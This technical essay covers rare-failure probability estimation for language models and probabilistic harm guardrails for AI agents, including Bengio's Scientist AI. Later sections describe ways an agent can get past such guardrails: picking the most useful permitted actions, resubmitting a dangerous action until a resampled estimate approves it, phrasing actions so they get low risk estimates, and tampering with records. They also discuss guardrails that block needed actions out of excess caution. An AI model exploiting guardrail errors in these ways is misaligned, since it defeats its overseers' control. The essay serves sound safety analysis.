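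One method estimates the probability of a language model's rare failures by importance sampling from an unsafe version of the same model. The unsafe version is the original model with a multiple of the difference between its average activations on safe and unsafe examples added to its activations as it writes. The estimates matched those of plain Monte Carlo but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

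Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token to limit the weights. This resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture but gives a much looser limit. If the original model supplies half of each token's probability, each token can at most double the weight, so the limit for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Choosing between the models once per answer would limit the weight to 2. Angell and colleagues can also use the unsafe model for only the first few tokens, which lowers the limit considerably.

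The accuracy check covers only prompts that produced at least one failure in 10,000 ordinary answers. Some reported estimates are far below one in 10,000, down to 5 × 10⁻¹². If a prompt produces no failures in 10,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on its failure probability. An estimate could therefore miss a type of harmful answer that is millions of times more likely than the estimate itself, and the check would not detect the error.

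In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) could check much smaller probabilities because they chose simpler events, mostly whether a given token appears anywhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Adding up the target token's probabilities along an ordinary answer, until the target first appears, gives an unbiased estimate even if the target never appears. This method gave them accurate reference values down to 10⁻⁹.

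Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to raise a score linked to the event, with a penalty for departing from the original model. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while plain Monte Carlo needed 92 million. Even counting training, the new method was about 950 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

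Estimation can take more samples when a failure can happen in several ways. In one comparison, an event that required three tokens in a fixed order took 1,152 samples. An event that required three tokens in any order was three times as likely but took 4,096, because the proposal had to cover all six orders.

Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't show whether the proposal covers every type of failing answer, the same problem as in the two-sided Gaussian tail. If the training score leaves out a type of failure, the penalty can't restore it. They also tested the Markov chain method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which generates new answers by making local changes to existing ones. It worked for moderately rare events but found no failures when the event's probability was below about 10⁻⁵.

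### Splitting unfinished answers

Liu and colleagues avoid a separate proposal by adapting weighted ensemble, a method from molecular simulation. The original model writes many answers in parallel, each starting with an equal weight. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished answers into bins according to the model's activations, which can indicate early whether an answer will be harmful. It then copies answers in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each bin's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

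The weighted ensemble estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but as with the level functions in adaptive splitting, this does not guarantee that a typical run is accurate. Weighted ensemble does have an advantage when failure can happen in two ways, because every occupied bin keeps at least one answer. An unusual beginning therefore survives if it has a bin to itself. The method will usually drop it if it shares a bin with ordinary beginnings, because survivors are picked in proportion to their weight.

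The same run also gives an unbiased estimate for a different definition of failure, because all the answers come from the original model. With importance sampling, a proposal trained on the old definition may put little probability on answers that fail under the new one.

### Small changes to the prompt

Even an exact probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to the probabilities for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest rewording. An evaluation that included only the original wording would have counted this request as safe.

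They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so most of the 309 questions probably had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of questions already in the first group. Testing whether it can predict the risk of a separate family of prompts would require that family to be missing from the first group, which is unlikely with a random split.

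## A guardrail that blocks actions by their estimated probability of harm

Some researchers propose a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code or sending messages. Before the agent carries out an action, a second system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. If the second system overlooks a way that harm could occur, its estimate may be too low and it may allow a dangerous action. For example, with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the two-sided Gaussian tail would permit an action whose true risk is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

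### Weighing many theories of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for such a guardrail. The system keeps a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which every observation raises or lowers depending on how well the theory predicted it, giving a posterior probability. Each theory also implies a probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

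Suppose the list contains three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 9% | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 1% | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The simplest estimate is the posterior average, which is the sum of the products, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from theory C, which is probably false. But if C is true, the risk is 2%, a hundred times the average.

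Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. The right member may be outnumbered, so the safest course is to follow the most worried member. To avoid giving far-fetched worries too much influence, they also take each member's plausibility into account. This leads to two cautious rules:

- The product rule finds the theory with the largest product and uses its probability of harm. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 2%.
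- The plausible-set rule keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and also gives 2%.

With α = 0.05, however, the plausible-set rule drops C and gives 10⁻⁵. The rule is meant to be cautious, but it would then permit an action that the plain average would block.

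### The bounds and their assumptions

The bound for the product rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories are all different, can be numbered in a list, and include the true theory, which has a prior above zero. With enough data, the true theory then has the highest posterior probability. If the rule picks another theory, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so it assigns a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. From that point on, the rule never underestimates the risk. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

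An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this reciprocal never rises. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

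If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the rule's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. For a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁵, which may admit a great many theories. Nobody knows which theory is true, so choosing α also requires guessing the true theory's prior. The product rule also has a version for dependent data, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior. For the three theories above, this gives an upper bound of 20, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

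### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had up to ten features, and its average reward was the number of those features that counted. The agent could see the features but didn't know which ones counted, so it started with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable theories. Rewards varied around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent could play up to 25 times, but the machine exploded and the episode ended if a reward exceeded a limit, set at the average reward of a typical best arm. Arms with higher average rewards were therefore more likely to cause an explosion.

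The experiment covered 10,000 episodes. A guardrail with access to the true theory almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds, but explosions were frequent at a threshold of 0.1, since a 10% risk taken 25 times in a row leads to an explosion 93% of the time. The posterior average also prevented explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones. The results of the plausible-set rule depended strongly on α. When α was near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked very few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

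They also measured how often the plausible-set rule overestimated the risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. For large α, the actual frequency was much higher than this bound, but the overestimates came mainly from the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of explosion, the rule usually underestimated the risk.

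The experiment shows the effect of α and the threshold, but it doesn't test rare harms or lists too long to search. Explosions were common, the true theory was always on the list, and a computer can check all 1,024 theories one by one.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. LawZero expects Scientist AI to evaluate other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones.

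*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the system's central component, the Predictor, a model trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data present most text as something a person claimed, not as fact. It is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, so it should have no incentive to understate a risk.

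The guardrail in this paper compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set limit. For rare harms, this amounts to limiting the ratio of the two probabilities. With a limit of 0.1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, because the log-odds rise by 6.9. It permits an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 1.05%, because the log-odds rise by 0.05, even though this answer adds 500 times as much risk as the blocked one.

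The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even behind the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

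Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One false belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors, just as one wrong assumption about smoothness made a surrogate misclassify every cold failure. Such shared causes could make R far larger than in the example. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

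Their safety argument also holds only if the risks of the actions the guardrail permits don't add up to an unacceptable total. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 10⁻⁴ probability of harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63%.

### Where sampling enters

No computer can average over every theory of the real world, so a practical guardrail has to sample. If it draws 50 theories from the posterior in the three-theory example, it has a 61% chance of never drawing C. Its estimate of the probability of harm would then be the average of the other two theories, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 110 times too low and well under the threshold. It needs around 300 draws for a 95% chance of including C. A theory with a posterior probability of 10⁻⁴ that predicts harm with certainty would also raise the true average to the threshold, and the guardrail would need about 30,000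 draws for a 95% chance of including it.

Sampling affects the cautious rules differently from an average. An average over random draws is unbiased, because the runs that include C overestimate the risk and offset those that miss it. But the highest value in a sample can never exceed the highest value in the full set, so if the plausible-set rule examines only some of the plausible theories, any resulting error makes the estimate too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

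The estimate can also leave out an outcome predicted by a theory the guardrail uses. For example, a theory may correctly predict that an action could cause a data leak or a power failure. If the simulated outcomes include only data leaks, the estimate omits the risk of a power failure.

Scientist AI uses a second model, the Explainer, to sample a few statements that may be relevant to a question. The Predictor judges whether they are true, and the system averages its answers over several such sets. Suppose an agent wants to restart a server on which a hospital's alarms depend. The Explainer might generate statements about lost data and downtime but none about the alarms. An ideal Predictor would still account for the alarms, because its probability of harm would already average over everything the statements leave out, but a real one may not. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use the Explainer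 partly because a neural network's immediate answers can be incoherent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

### Errors that more sampling cannot correct

With enough draws, the estimate approaches the posterior average. But the posterior can be wrong if the true theory isn't on the list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses accumulate, almost all of the posterior probability goes to one theory, then to the other, and it keeps switching forever.

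In other cases, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. Such a theory can still omit a rare hazard, because missing something that happens once in 10,000 actions barely worsens its predictions overall. If the favored theories omit the hazard, drawing more samples from the posterior makes the estimated probability of harm more precise but doesn't correct its error.

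Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make the same distinction. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the exact posterior for its data, but their theorems don't establish whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor also measures harm by the posterior, not by what happens in the real world. They exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

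They recommend a safety margin for approximation errors. If the Predictor's estimates are probably within some distance of the posterior, the guardrail can subtract that distance from its threshold. A margin of one percentage point works for a threshold of 10%, but it would block every action at a threshold of 10⁻⁴, so the Predictor's errors on rare harms have to be far smaller.

The plausible-set rule does protect against one error that data can't reveal. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that, for small enough α, the set very probably contains both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so, before any data distinguish the two theories.

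### The costs of high and low estimates

If a harmful outcome is 10,000 times as bad as losing one useful action, permitting an action is worthwhile when its risk is below 10⁻⁴, which is one way to arrive at that threshold. Overestimating the risk loses at most one useful action, but underestimating it can produce a net expected loss equivalent to 9,999 useful actions if the action is certain to cause harm. If the true risk is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, the net expected loss from permitting the action is 0.9 of a useful action. Small errors near the threshold are therefore about equally harmful in either direction, while large errors are far more harmful when the estimate is too low.

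The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Users see when the guardrail blocks an action and can ask someone to review it. A permitted action with a risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ goes well 99.98% of the time, so permitting it looks like the correct decision. The agent would have to take about 16,000 such actions for a 95% chance of at least one harmful outcome. If operators adjust the guardrail in response to complaints, they will tend to loosen it.

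### An agent that searches for the best permitted action

A guardrail's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the actions an agent chooses. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, of which eighty have a true risk of 10⁻⁵ and twenty have a true risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The guardrail correctly estimates the risk of the safer actions. For each dangerous action, it has a 10% chance of missing a failure region and estimating the risk at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the threshold. On average it permits 82 actions, of which two are dangerous.

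An agent that picked one of these at random would choose a dangerous action about 2% of the time. But if the dangerous actions are also the most useful, as in the exploding bandit, an agent that picks the most useful permitted action will choose a dangerous one whenever the guardrail has permitted at least one of the twenty. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The average risk of the chosen action is then 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, only about 12% less than without a guardrail.

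The agent only has to prefer useful actions; it doesn't have to know about the errors or intend to exploit them. A more capable agent might learn which descriptions of an action lead to low estimates, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list such loopholes among the open problems. If the guardrail draws a new sample for every request, the agent could also submit one dangerous action twenty times and have the same 88% chance of getting it approved at least once.

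When random sampling causes the errors, taking the highest of three independent estimates reduces the chance of missing the region from 10% to 0.1%, and the chance that the agent chooses a dangerous action from 88% to 2%. This doesn't help if all three estimates miss the same region, as repeated runs did in the two-sided tail. When the errors have a single common cause, the guardrail permits either all twenty dangerous actions or none. The chance of a dangerous choice is then only 10%, but if the cause is a gap in the world model, the same error will recur on every similar task.

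### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) P(A) + P(X given not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹. They suppose that the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reported figure.

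The same formula applies to a missed region. If an estimate of 10⁻⁹ has a 1% chance of missing a region with probability 10⁻⁴, the corrected estimate is 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶. The original estimate hardly affects the result, since an estimate of 10⁻¹² would also give about 10⁻⁶.

Ord and colleagues support their assumptions with evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. One safety analysis of a particle accelerator put the annual risk of a catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁹ after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Two researchers found a flaw in the safety argument after the accelerator had been running for five years.

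"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into those of calculation, model and theory. Missing a region through poor sampling is an error of calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error that resembles a missed region. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that produced most of the energy.

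The formula's weakness is that its most important inputs are guesses. Ord and colleagues accept this but argue that even crude values show when an estimate is too low to take at face value. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if their correction has only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate of 10⁻⁹ should rise to about 10⁻⁷.

Adding 10⁻⁶ to every action's estimated probability of harm, to account for missed regions, makes little difference to a guardrail with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, but would make one with a threshold of 10⁻⁷ block every action, including harmless ones. To be useful at such low thresholds, the guardrail would have to estimate the chance of a missed region separately for each action, for instance by assigning a higher chance to unfamiliar actions. The bounds in the 2024 paper have a similar limit. With δ = 1%, they allow a 1% chance that the true theory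 will at some point drop out of the plausible set, and they don't limit the risk if it does.

### How far the remedies help

The cautious rules reduce the risk that a correct but unpopular theory has too little influence. They can't help with a theory that nobody listed or that the search didn't find.

A one-sided estimate is meant to give an upper limit on the risk. By the rule of three, if 30,000 independent simulated outcomes of an action include no harm, the action's risk is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The guardrail would need that many simulations for every action, and the limit would apply to the risk in the world model, which may differ from the risk in the real world. Deep-PrAE's upper bound can need fewer simulations, but it assumes that more extreme inputs are never safer, which is hard to interpret for actions described in words.

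Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁵ would block the action with the estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but not the one whose estimate fell to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ because the sample missed theory C. Forecasts for language models can be almost 1,000 times too low when a rare family of prompts is missing. A threshold low enough to allow for such errors would also block many safe actions.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that taking tiny probabilities of disaster seriously would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues address a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They argue that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it, so the risks cancel out. Scientist AI's guardrail uses similar reasoning when it compares releasing an answer with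 withholding it.

Extra layers of defence help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a second guardrail also misses 10% of dangerous actions. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the agent with 100 actions chooses a dangerous one 18% of the time instead of 88%. If both guardrails rely on the same world model, the improvement may be very small. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules such as limits on which files an agent may open. These rules don't depend on a probability estimate, so they can stop an action whose risk the estimator missed. But each rule covers only one class of dangers, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether existing rules meet the needs of real deployments.

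Two papers from November 2026 prove that some guardrail errors are unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* considers a language model that can produce any text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, and for some policies no such algorithm exists. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* reaches a similar result for the programs that an agent runs. Bengio's proposal accepts some errors in exchange for a limit on the probability of harm, so these results don't refute it.

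Blocking every doubtful action can also be dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that even a guardrail that stops every unsafe output can create risk through what it blocks. If an agent monitoring a power grid proposes an emergency shutdown, blocking the shutdown may cause the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.
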